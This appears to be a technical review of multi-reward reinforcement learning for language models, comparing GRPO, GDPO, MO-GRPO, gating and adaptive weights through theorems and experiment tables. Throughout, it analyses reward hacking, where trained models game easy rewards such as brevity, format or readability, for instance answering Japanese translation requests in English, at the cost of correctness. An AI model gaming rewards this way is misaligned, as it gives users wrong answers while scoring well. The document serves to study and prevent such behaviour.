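|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, fairly short | +1 | +0.63 | +1.63 | +1.4 |
| B: correct, long | +1 | −1.26 | −0.26 | +0.2 |
| C: wrong, very short | −1 | +1.26 | +0.26 | −0.2 |
| D: wrong, fairly long | −1 | −0.63 | −1.63 | −1.4 |

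GRPO slightly favoured the correct answer B over the wrong answer C. Standardising each reward separately reverses this, because brevity had the smaller spread and the method enlarges it to match that of correctness. Training would now reinforce C and discourage B.

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves the general version. Standardising each component separately divides its chosen weight by its spread, so the trade-off between raw scores shifts whenever the spreads do. In the group of four, equal weights become about 39% on correctness and 61% on brevity. GRPO, unlike separate standardising, keeps the designer's ratio, so by this standard it is the faithful method.

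Each camp says the other's method distorts the weights, and I think both are right about their own cases. They disagree about what a weight means. If the scores share a natural unit, such as money, the weights are already exchange rates, and standardising each score separately distorts them. Reward-model scores have no such unit, so weights of 1 and 1 on them don't express a considered priority, and equal influence is a sensible default. Even then, separate standardising amplifies small differences whether or not they matter. If eight answers differ in length by only a few words, it stretches those differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

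Standardising each reward separately also creates hidden weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards raise each other's influence. Suppose a designer uses two politeness scores with a correlation of 0.8 and one correctness score unrelated to either. Under the formula of Ichihara and colleagues, each politeness score has a correlation of 0.84 with the advantage and correctness only 0.47, so the designer has in effect counted politeness almost twice.

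Groups in which a reward never varies create a different hidden weight. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, correctness contributes nothing to any advantage, with or without standardising. According to *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), a reward's total influence under an idealised form of GDPO is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, correctness varies in only about 15% of groups of eight. If it follows a format half the time, the format reward varies in 99% of them. Format therefore has between six and seven times the influence of correctness. Without standardising, influence would depend on variance and the ratio would be about thirteen, so GDPO roughly halves it.

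### Distinctions that GRPO loses

*GDPO* identifies another problem with standardising the sum, using a minimal example. A policy gives two responses to a prompt, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so a response that earns both rewards gets no more reinforcement than a response that earns one. (*GDPO* uses the sample standard deviation. The population version, which the other examples here use, would give −1 and +1.)

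When a group has only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation always cancels the size of the gap between their rewards, because that gap is the only variation in the group. Standardising each reward separately gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. Skipping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, also distinguishes the cases, giving ±0.5 and ±1.

*GDPO* also claims that standardising each reward separately can distinguish responses whose totals are all equal. In its example, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The example fails when the weights are equal, because the standardised scores are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the negatives of these for the second, so every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues prove that this happens in any group where each response earns exactly one of the two rewards.

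*GDPO* also counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. As groups grow, standardising each score separately produces many more than GRPO does, but a higher count is weak evidence that a method is better. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's advantage depends on a response's scores only through their weighted sum, and treats this as lost information. But if the weights express what the designer wants, two responses with the same sum are equally good and should receive the same advantage. GRPO also gives the same advantages to a group with totals 0 and 1 as to a group with totals 0 and 2, which is more troubling because those sums differ.

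### An easy reward against a hard one

Li and colleagues study how such updates accumulate over training. The preceding section used the two main options in their model to find which weights make correctness the better-paid choice. The full model has one prompt, a primary reward such as correctness, an auxiliary reward such as brevity, and three actions:

- The null action earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward too.
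- The primary-favouring action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the two rewards. When η = 0, no response earns both. They call ρ the primary success rate, which is small for hard problems.

The policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each action. A higher logit makes the action more probable. At each step the policy samples a group of n responses, and the logit of each action moves in proportion to the total advantage of the responses that used it. Li and colleagues replace this random movement with its average, which gives a fixed path from any starting point.

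The first theorem concerns symmetric rules for combining the rewards, which give a response the same score for earning only the primary reward as for earning only the auxiliary one. It assumes that earning one reward scores higher than earning neither, and that earning both scores at least as high as earning one. An equally weighted sum satisfies these conditions. If η and ρ are also both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1 from any starting policy, including one that almost always favours the primary reward.

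The proof begins with average payments. With probability η, both main actions earn both rewards and receive the same amount. The rest of the time, the auxiliary-favouring action is certain to earn one reward, while the primary-favouring action does so only with probability ρ. The auxiliary-favouring action therefore leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

In the preceding section's example, with equal weights, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the lead is 0.09.

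A higher average reward does not guarantee a higher average advantage, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole group. To address this, Li and colleagues show that a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other rewards stay fixed. They then pair the two actions' random reward draws so that both actions earn both rewards on the same draws. The auxiliary-favouring action earns at least as much as the other on every paired draw, and more on some, so its average advantage is higher whatever the current policy.

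Even so, the primary-favouring action can become more likely at first. Each action's update is also proportional to its probability, so a common action with a modest advantage can grow faster than a rare one with a larger advantage. In one example the policy starts with 50% on the null action, 5% on the auxiliary-favouring action and 45% on the primary-favouring one, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Both main actions grow at first, and the primary-favouring one gains most of the probability that the null action loses. Advantages average to zero, so once the null action has almost vanished, the auxiliary-favouring action, which has the higher reward, must have a positive advantage and the primary-favouring one a negative advantage. The auxiliary-favouring action reaches 99% after about 10,000 steps. If the true reward is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, it first rises and then falls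 towards 0.19, although the primary-favouring action would have given 0.83.

Whether this outcome is reward hacking depends on what the designer values. If only the primary reward matters, it is reward hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the auxiliary reward also matters, it is reward hacking only when ρ times the true weight on the primary reward exceeds the true weight on the auxiliary reward. For a designer who values the two equally, the outcome is not a problem, because the policy has found the action with the highest true reward.

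The theorem also holds for Dr. GRPO and for exact policy gradient, which moves the policy towards higher average reward without standardising anything. The result therefore doesn't depend on standardisation. With equal weights, the auxiliary-favouring action has a higher aggregate reward, so any method that successfully maximises the aggregate will come to favour it.

In this simplified model, each response is a single choice, the rewards are binary, and η and ρ never change, so the policy cannot get better at mathematics or learn to write correct answers that are also short. Convergence can also be extremely slow, taking about a million steps from one starting point with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, far more than a typical training run. Replacing sampled groups with averages seems to matter less. Li and colleagues ran 300 simulations with randomly sampled groups in the special case η = 0 and ρ =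 1, where whichever main action starts ahead should win. The auxiliary-favouring action started ahead and won in every GRPO run, at close to the predicted speed.

The theorem does not cover separately standardised rewards, because that method can give different advantages to a response that earns only the primary reward and one that earns only the auxiliary reward. Li and colleagues studied this case numerically. With groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, they found that a policy that almost always favours the primary reward is unstable when η is below about 0.18. For example, if seven of the eight responses attempt the primary reward, six might earn it without the auxiliary reward and one might fail. If the eighth earns only the auxiliary reward, it gets +2.65 for being the only response to earn that reward and −1.73 for missing the primary one, a net advantage of +0.91. When η is larger, more of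 the correct answers also earn the auxiliary reward, so the bonus for earning it is smaller. Above the threshold, the policy can end up favouring either action, depending on where it starts.

### Why small weights fail on hard prompts

In the model, giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight solves the problem under exact policy gradient, as long as the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below the preceding section's threshold, ρ. This remedy can fail under GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight.

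Suppose that in a group of eight, two responses earn only the auxiliary reward and six earn nothing. If the auxiliary weight is w, the rewards are w, w and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25w and their standard deviation is about 0.433w. The advantage of each of the two is

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w ≈ 1.73

The weight w cancels, so the advantage is 1.73 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. Without the division, the advantage would be 0.375 when w is 0.5 and 0.00075 when w is 0.001.

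Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the effect only at tiny weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* gives the constant as 0.0001, at which a weight of 0.001 still produces an advantage of about 1.41.

The weight matters again when the group contains a success on the primary reward. Suppose one of the six failures were instead a correct but long answer with a reward of 1. At w = 0.5, the correct answer would have an advantage of +2.12 and the two short wrong answers +0.71. At w = 0.001, the correct answer would have +2.65 and the short wrong answers −0.38. A small weight therefore keeps training from reinforcing short wrong answers in groups that contain a correct one. If each response has a 30% chance of being correct, only 6% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If the chance is 2%, 85% of groups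 contain none, and in those groups any short wrong answers are reinforced as strongly as they would be with a large weight.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for the opposite case, in which every response earns the main reward. They train a model on mathematics competition problems and reward answers that agree with the majority of the group, without using the known solutions. Responses that agree can also receive a small bonus or penalty based on the model's own word probabilities. This adjustment is at most 0.05, while the scores of agreeing and disagreeing responses differ by about 2, so it can never change which of the two scores higher. But when all the responses agree, the adjustment is the only part of the reward that varies, and standardising enlarges it to the usual size. If the majority is wrong, the bonus trains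 the policy to choose among wrong answers.

Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be for the primary-favouring action to win. The table gives the largest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight when no response can earn both rewards. In the first GRPO column, 85% of responses initially favour the primary reward and 5% favour the auxiliary one. In the second, the initial shares are 10% and 60%.

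| Primary success rate ρ | Exact policy gradient | GRPO, mostly primary at the start | GRPO, mostly auxiliary at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that even a ratio of 0.001 fails. On easy prompts, GRPO tolerates larger auxiliary weights than exact policy gradient does because of the same cancellation. If seven responses earn only the primary reward and one earns only the auxiliary reward, the latter receives an advantage of −2.65, even if its reward is only slightly lower. On hard prompts, the cancellation has the opposite effect. When ρ is 0.2 or less, no ratio down to 0.001 is safe from either starting point.

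These thresholds were observed numerically, not proved, and are less severe when some responses can earn both rewards. With η = 0.1 and a policy that initially gave few responses favouring the auxiliary reward, the primary weight had to be about 1.1, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.9 times the auxiliary weight at success rates (ρ) of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. These ratios are close to the 1/ρ rule for exact policy gradient. But at ρ = 0.3, a primary weight five times the auxiliary weight still failed when most initial responses favoured the auxiliary reward.

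A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, but the same weight applies to all of them. Under exact policy gradient, a designer could in principle set the ratio below the smallest ρ in the set. Judging by the model, no positive weight is safe under GRPO if a few of the prompts are hard enough.

The model probably understates the harm on those prompts. At ρ = 0.02, giving up on correctness loses almost nothing at first, since nearly every attempt fails anyway. But a real policy might have learned to solve the problem with practice. It also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of guessing on hard problems may spread to problems it could have solved. This is at least consistent with Li and colleagues' training runs on language models, in which a smaller auxiliary weight often delayed a collapse in correctness without preventing it.

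### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

If the trouble is that the auxiliary reward pays on its own, a designer can stop paying it on its own. This is called gating. Li and colleagues use the formula

R = primary × (1 + λ · auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the auxiliary bonus. With λ = 1, a response earns 1 for both rewards, 0.5 for the primary reward alone, and 0 otherwise. *GDPO* describes a version for graded scores, which pays the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a chosen threshold.

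Li and colleagues' second theorem shows that gating reverses the result of the first. For any positive λ, if ρ is above zero and η is below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the primary-favouring action to 1 from any starting policy. The proof uses the same matched draws to show that the primary-favouring action now never earns less than the auxiliary-favouring one. When both actions earn both rewards, their total rewards are equal. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action earns nothing, while the primary-favouring action earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ.

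In the group where two responses earned only the auxiliary reward and six earned nothing, all eight rewards are now zero, so the division has no differences to enlarge and every advantage is zero. A failed group on a hard prompt therefore produces no update, whereas previously it trained the policy to give short, wrong answers.

Hard prompts remain just as hard to learn under this protection. The policy gets no signal until it happens to succeed, and convergence slows as ρ approaches zero. With ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, training from one starting point takes about 1.2 million steps. If neither action can ever earn the primary reward, the policy never changes.

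The choice of λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three levels of reward: both rewards, the primary reward alone, and neither. If every response is correct and some are short, the short ones get the same advantage for any positive λ, as in Gwak and Ritter's unanimous groups. A designer therefore cannot weaken the pressure towards brevity on easy prompts by choosing a small bonus. The theorem covers only a single prompt, so it does not show whether a policy that learns to shorten its reasoning on easy problems will also shorten it on hard ones.

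Gating also makes the whole reward depend on the accuracy of the primary reward. If the correctness checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer passes the gate and receives the brevity bonus as well. The theorem still holds, but the favoured action is then the one the checker accepts, even if it is wrong.

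## Experiments that rescale each reward before adding

Gating changes when a reward is given, while standardising each reward separately changes only its scale. Standardising should therefore help when one reward dominates because its scores vary more. The experiments mostly support this, but in several of them the reward with the larger spread was also easier to game, so it is hard to tell which problem the rescaling solved.

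### A bandit with three noise levels

Ichihara and colleagues first tried their method, MO-GRPO, on a bandit, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the 50 arms had a hidden value. Three reward functions returned that value plus random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second also subtracted a tenth of the first, which made the two harder to learn together. Over 5,000 steps and five random seeds, MO-GRPO found better arms faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards.

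On average, though, all three rewards rank the arms in the same order, so no policy could gain on one by losing on another. GRPO struggled because the summed reward was mostly noise. While the policy still picks arms at random, an arm's true value correlates with its advantage at about 0.3 under GRPO and about 0.9 under MO-GRPO. The bandit experiment shows that a noisy reward can outweigh accurate ones, but it doesn't test what happens when two goals conflict.

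### Translations that came back in English

The rewards in the translation experiments do conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation's accuracy against a human reference. The other was jReadability, which measures how easy Japanese text is to read. For Llama's translations, the spread of readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of accuracy scores, depending on the kind of text. GRPO favoured readability, as expected from this difference in spread.

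| Llama, English to Japanese | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Llama raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing in Japanese. In one example, the GRPO-trained model answered a translation request with a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model wrote a clumsy Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. With equal weights, the English answer totals 1.56 and the Japanese translation totals 1.09.

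This is a flaw in the scorers as well as an imbalance of scale. A readability measure for Japanese should not give an English sentence 0.99, and the accuracy score fell by only 0.12 for an answer that translated nothing.

A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, helps separate the two faults. Before training, Llama gave non-Chinese answers 14.7% of the time. GRPO raised that to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then patched the readability scorer so that it heavily penalized any answer not in Chinese. With the patch, non-Chinese answers fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate over the base model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's was 74.0% with the patch, so the gap between the methods shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5.

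After the patch, the readability reward still varied more than the accuracy reward, so it had more influence under GRPO. This did little harm once the policy could no longer exploit the readability reward. Rescaling had worked mainly by reducing a faulty reward's influence, and repairing the reward worked about as well. Rescaling has the advantage that nobody needs to find the fault first, but it would make things worse if the faulty reward varied less than the other, because standardising would then amplify it.

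The size of the problem also varied between models. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57. On Sarashina, a Japanese model, increasing the group size from two responses to six lowered GRPO's accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.64 and raised its readability score from 0.77 to 0.87, while MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed.

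Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and spread once, from older translation data, and keeping those numbers fixed. This also prevented reward hacking, but the results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Unlike per-group standardising, fixed scales make a point of readability worth the same amount of accuracy on every prompt. However, they warn that the right scales differ between kinds of text, which could make training with fixed scales unstable.

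### What the outside judge can establish

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, determined the win rates by comparing each trained model's translations with those of its base model. None of the models was trained against this judge, so a high win rate can't come from learning to exploit it. The judge can also detect gross failures, and a model that answered translation requests in the wrong language lost to its base model, as it should have.

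Finer comparisons are less reliable. For Qwen, Dr. GRPO had the same rounded scores as the base model, 0.67 for accuracy and 0.66 for readability, yet the judge preferred its translations 69.6% of the time. MO-GRPO scored only 0.01 higher on readability, but its win rate was 88.8%. The judge must be responding to something that the two rewards barely measure, which could be real quality or a quirk of the judge. For Sarashina, GRPO won 66.0% of comparisons even though its accuracy score had fallen from 0.66 to 0.62. Ichihara and colleagues ran no human evaluation, so the win rates cannot show how much accuracy a reader would give up for easier text.

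The instruction-following experiment had no outside judge. It combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Under GRPO, Llama's reward-model score rose from 5.26 to 5.56 and its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. Under MO-GRPO, the scores finished at 5.28 and 0.42, almost where they began. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict. It protects the length score, but a developer could get nearly the same result by not training the model. A better outcome would be higher-quality answers of the same length, which neither method produced.

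### GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and code

*GDPO*, from researchers at Nvidia, tests the same idea on tasks where programs can check the answers. In the tool-calling task, Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call external functions. The format reward was either 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model's accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and its rates of correct formatting were nearly equal.

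Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but the smaller model never produced the correct format. The division does not change the balance between rewards within a group, so the cause is probably a difference in scale between groups. When every response in a group has the same correctness, the division enlarges any difference in format reward until it is comparable to the differences in other groups. Without the division, the format difference is at most one point, while differences in other groups can reach six points, so format has less influence on training.

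In the mathematics task, one reward was 1 for a correct answer and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps on competition-level problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table lists accuracy and then the share of responses over the length limit on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of five test sets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
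|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO and had fewer over-long responses for every model. But both methods left all three models less accurate than before training, by as much as 9.1 percentage points for GRPO and 6.8 for GDPO. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps of two or three points between the methods amount to about one problem. On the other four test sets, GDPO always had fewer over-long responses but was not always more accurate. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, for instance, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of them.

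Standardising each reward separately may explain GDPO's tighter control of length. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, eight are correct and one is too long. In the raw sum, being too long lowers an answer's score by one point, the same as being wrong. After separate standardising, being too long lowers it by about 4.1 and being wrong lowers it by 2, because the length reward has a smaller spread. GDPO therefore penalises length violations more heavily as they become rarer. For the same reason, it rewards correct answers more when they are rare, which could account for some of its advantage on difficult problems.

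The coding task added a reward for programs that run without errors. With only the rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO's across four test sets, with similar length violations. With all three rewards, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO had fewer over-long responses and fewer bugs on every set. The length reward in these runs was already gated, given only when a program passed every test, so the results provide little evidence about whether rescaling alone can control an easy reward.

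### Comparisons by other researchers

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, provide the cleanest test, because one of their experiments changes only whether the rewards are standardised before or after they are added. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without known solutions. One reward measured how many of the sampled answers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's confidence in its own words, on a much larger scale. When they added the rewards first, the confidence reward contributed 10 to 20 times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. After 280 steps, the model solved 46.5% of a set of grade-school problems when they added first and 67.2% when they standardised first.

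The confidence reward was also more dangerous, because models trained on it alone learned to repeat a short, confident template that never reached an answer. As with the translations, the reward with the larger spread had to be scaled down. Even with rescaling, training degenerated at around step 240 without an additional penalty on the tokens that were making the policy too predictable.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards with very different scales, a learned preference score and a 0-or-1 checklist of whether the picture matched its description. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, but training on both with GDPO raised both. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes the same standardising step for models that classify images. It argues that a format reward can reach its maximum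 early and then dominate the total. This is doubtful, because a reward loses its influence under GRPO once every response earns it.

The benefit is much smaller in two comparisons by researchers proposing rival methods. *CorrGRPO* trained coding models on seven rewards whose weights ranged from 0.05 to 0.60. Averaged over four benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, GDPO scored 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%. CorrGRPO's method keeps the designer's ratio between the rewards and changes only the size of each group's update. It beat both at every size, so balancing the components was not the main source of improvement there.

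*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* compared the methods on tool calling and measured accuracy on prompts outside the training set. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474, averaged over seven runs. With three rewards, GRPO scored 0.397 and GDPO 0.446, but GRPO's results varied far more between runs, so part of GDPO's advantage may come from having fewer bad runs. With four rewards, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO in the two runs with available scores. In these experiments, as in CorrGRPO's, most of the rewards lay between 0 and 1, so standardising had less imbalance to correct.

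### Lowering a weight or adding a gate

The correctness and length rewards in *GDPO*'s mathematics experiments were both binary, so neither had a larger scale. Even so, under both methods the policy learned to satisfy the length limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. *GDPO* therefore tests two ways to prioritize correctness. One lowers the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The other gives the length reward only when the answer is correct.

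The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, again as accuracy followed by the share of over-long responses. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of responses were over-long.

| Weight on length | GRPO, ungated | GDPO, ungated | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
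| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without a gate, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, over 95% of responses stayed within it. Accuracy rose as the weight fell, by 3.1 percentage points under GRPO and 1.6 under GDPO, but no ungated run matched the model's accuracy before training. With the gate, GDPO exceeded that accuracy at every weight, and GRPO did so at every weight below 1.

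The raw rewards may explain why the weights had so little effect. If length has weight w, a response's expected reward is its chance of being correct, plus w if it stays within the limit. Exceeding the limit therefore raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. This is impossible at a weight of 1, and at 0.5 it requires an increase of more than 50 percentage points. Few problems benefit that much from extra length, so the policy has nearly the same incentive to be brief at 0.5 as at 1.

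With the gate, a short response's expected reward is 1 + w times its chance of being correct. Suppose short answers solve a hard problem 10% of the time and long ones 25% of the time. Without the gate, the short answer has the higher expected reward at a weight of only 0.25 (0.35 against 0.25). With the gate, the long answer has the higher expected reward even at a weight of 1 (0.25 against 0.20). The gated reward favours the short answer only when 1 + w exceeds the long answer's chance of being correct divided by the short answer's, so the same weight can favour long answers on hard problems and short answers on easy ones.

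By the same arithmetic, an ungated weight of 0.1 would also favour the long answer in this example. *GDPO* tested no weight below 0.25, so its results show that the useful range can lie well below the values a designer would naturally try, not that weights are powerless. The useful range also depends on the problem. If extra length raised the chance of success only from 2% to 6%, the ungated weight would have to be below 0.04, whereas the gate would still work at full weight.

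The gate's higher accuracy came with many more over-long responses, and no ungated run had a similar rate of them. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of gating from the benefit of letting the model write more. Comparing the two gated columns is fairer because their rewards are identical and only the standardising differs. With the gate, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO and had fewer over-long responses at every weight, so rescaling still helps when the easy reward can't be earned on its own.

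*GDPO* also claims that the weights become more predictable with the gate in place. This is true of GRPO, whose over-length rate rises steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight falls. Under GDPO, the rate jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changes, so a designer would find it hard to choose a rate between those two.

Standardising removes the advantage a reward gets from having a larger spread, as the confidence reward did in Joarder and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't remove the length reward's advantage, which was that a policy could earn it on almost every attempt, because rescaling a reward doesn't make it harder to earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's log in which four variants of GDPO failed, also recommends gating auxiliary rewards on correctness. Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO could end up optimising only the easier reward.

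## Experiments in which an easy reward displaces a hard one

A reward can dominate training simply because the policy learns it sooner. In *COPO*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with rewards for format and correctness. Format is much easier to learn, so the policy soon writes well-formatted answers but neglects the reasoning. The answers in each group then score alike, so the advantages shrink towards zero and learning stops.

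Han and colleagues offer this as an explanation but did not measure it, since their main runs rewarded only correctness. Their closest evidence is a side experiment on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that earned 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. It learned the format within 40 steps but was too weak to find correct answers, so most groups had no advantage and learning stalled. Format didn't displace correctness here because the model got almost no answers right to begin with. A better test needs a model that can already solve many of the problems.

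### A collapse in five steps

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used such a model. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 55.9% of problems, averaged over three mathematics test sets. They trained it using GRPO with three equally weighted rewards:

- The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer.
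- The format reward is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block.
- The length reward is 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stops.

Programs compute all three rewards, and each measures what it should. Even so, between steps 35 and 40 the average aggregate reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together must have gained about 0.70. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers that earned both easy rewards came to dominate. Groups then contained few correct answers to reinforce, which made recovery difficult. Final accuracy on the test sets was 37.5%.

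A likely reason for the short answers is that the format and length rewards both mostly rewarded finishing in time. The length reward alone doesn't explain them, since a response could use 2,800 tokens without penalty. A response that hits the limit before closing its answer block loses both rewards, and probably the accuracy reward too. A short guess that always finishes earns at least 2 points, while a long attempt that finishes two times in three averages at most 2, even if every finished answer is right. Equal weights on the three rewards therefore put roughly twice as much weight on finishing as on being correct.

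### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues propose recalculating the weights during training from running averages of each reward. For every reward, their method multiplies three factors, shown here with the settings for mathematics:

shortfall = softplus(5 × (mean of all rewards − mean of this reward))

volatility = 1 + spread of this reward / mean of this reward

progress = softplus(−5 × latest change in the mean of this reward)

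Softplus(x) is ln(1 + e^x), a smooth function that is near zero for very negative x and near x for large positive x. The method then scales the three products so that the weights average 1. A reward gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving.

At step 40 of the collapsed run, accuracy averaged 0.09, and format and length each averaged about 0.94. If the running averages settled at those values, the shortfall factor would be 2.9 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others, and the volatility factor would be about 4.1 for accuracy and 1.25 for each of the others. The weights would then be about 2.87 on accuracy and 0.07 on each of the others. A wrong answer with perfect format and length would earn 0.13 points, compared with 3 for a correct one.

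*DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed two simpler rules. The inverse rule divides each weight by the reward's average plus 1, so low-scoring rewards count for more. The delta rule favours the rewards that have recently improved most. Both rules also include a bonus for rarely sampled rewards. Without that bonus, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the inverse rule cannot give one reward more than twice the weight of another. At step 40 it would weight accuracy only 1.8 times as heavily as format, compared with 44 times under Yuan and colleagues' method.

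This table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over the three test sets. In the third row, accuracy had twice the weight of each of the other rewards throughout training.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal, fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Favouring accuracy, fixed | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
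| Inverse rule | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| Delta rule | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Shortfall, volatility and progress | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The adaptive weights in the last row gave the highest accuracy but the lowest plain average of the three scores of any trained policy. A designer who valued the three scores equally should prefer the policy trained with equal fixed weights, which averaged 75.4 against 66.8. Most designers of a mathematics model would not, which suggests that the equal weights were a default and did not reflect what they wanted.

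Misstated weights are only part of the problem. The delta rule beat equal fixed weights on all three scores, so training with equal weights missed a policy that was better even by the equally weighted aggregate. The early move to short guesses seems to have kept training from reaching that policy.

The 60.7% figure probably overstates how well the adaptive method works. It comes from a single run with the best of the twelve configurations that Yuan and colleagues tried. The other eleven averaged 57.4% and ranged from 54.5% to 59.1%, so the method reliably prevented the collapse but may have added little to the original accuracy. They also did no run trained on accuracy alone, so it is unclear whether the other two rewards helped.

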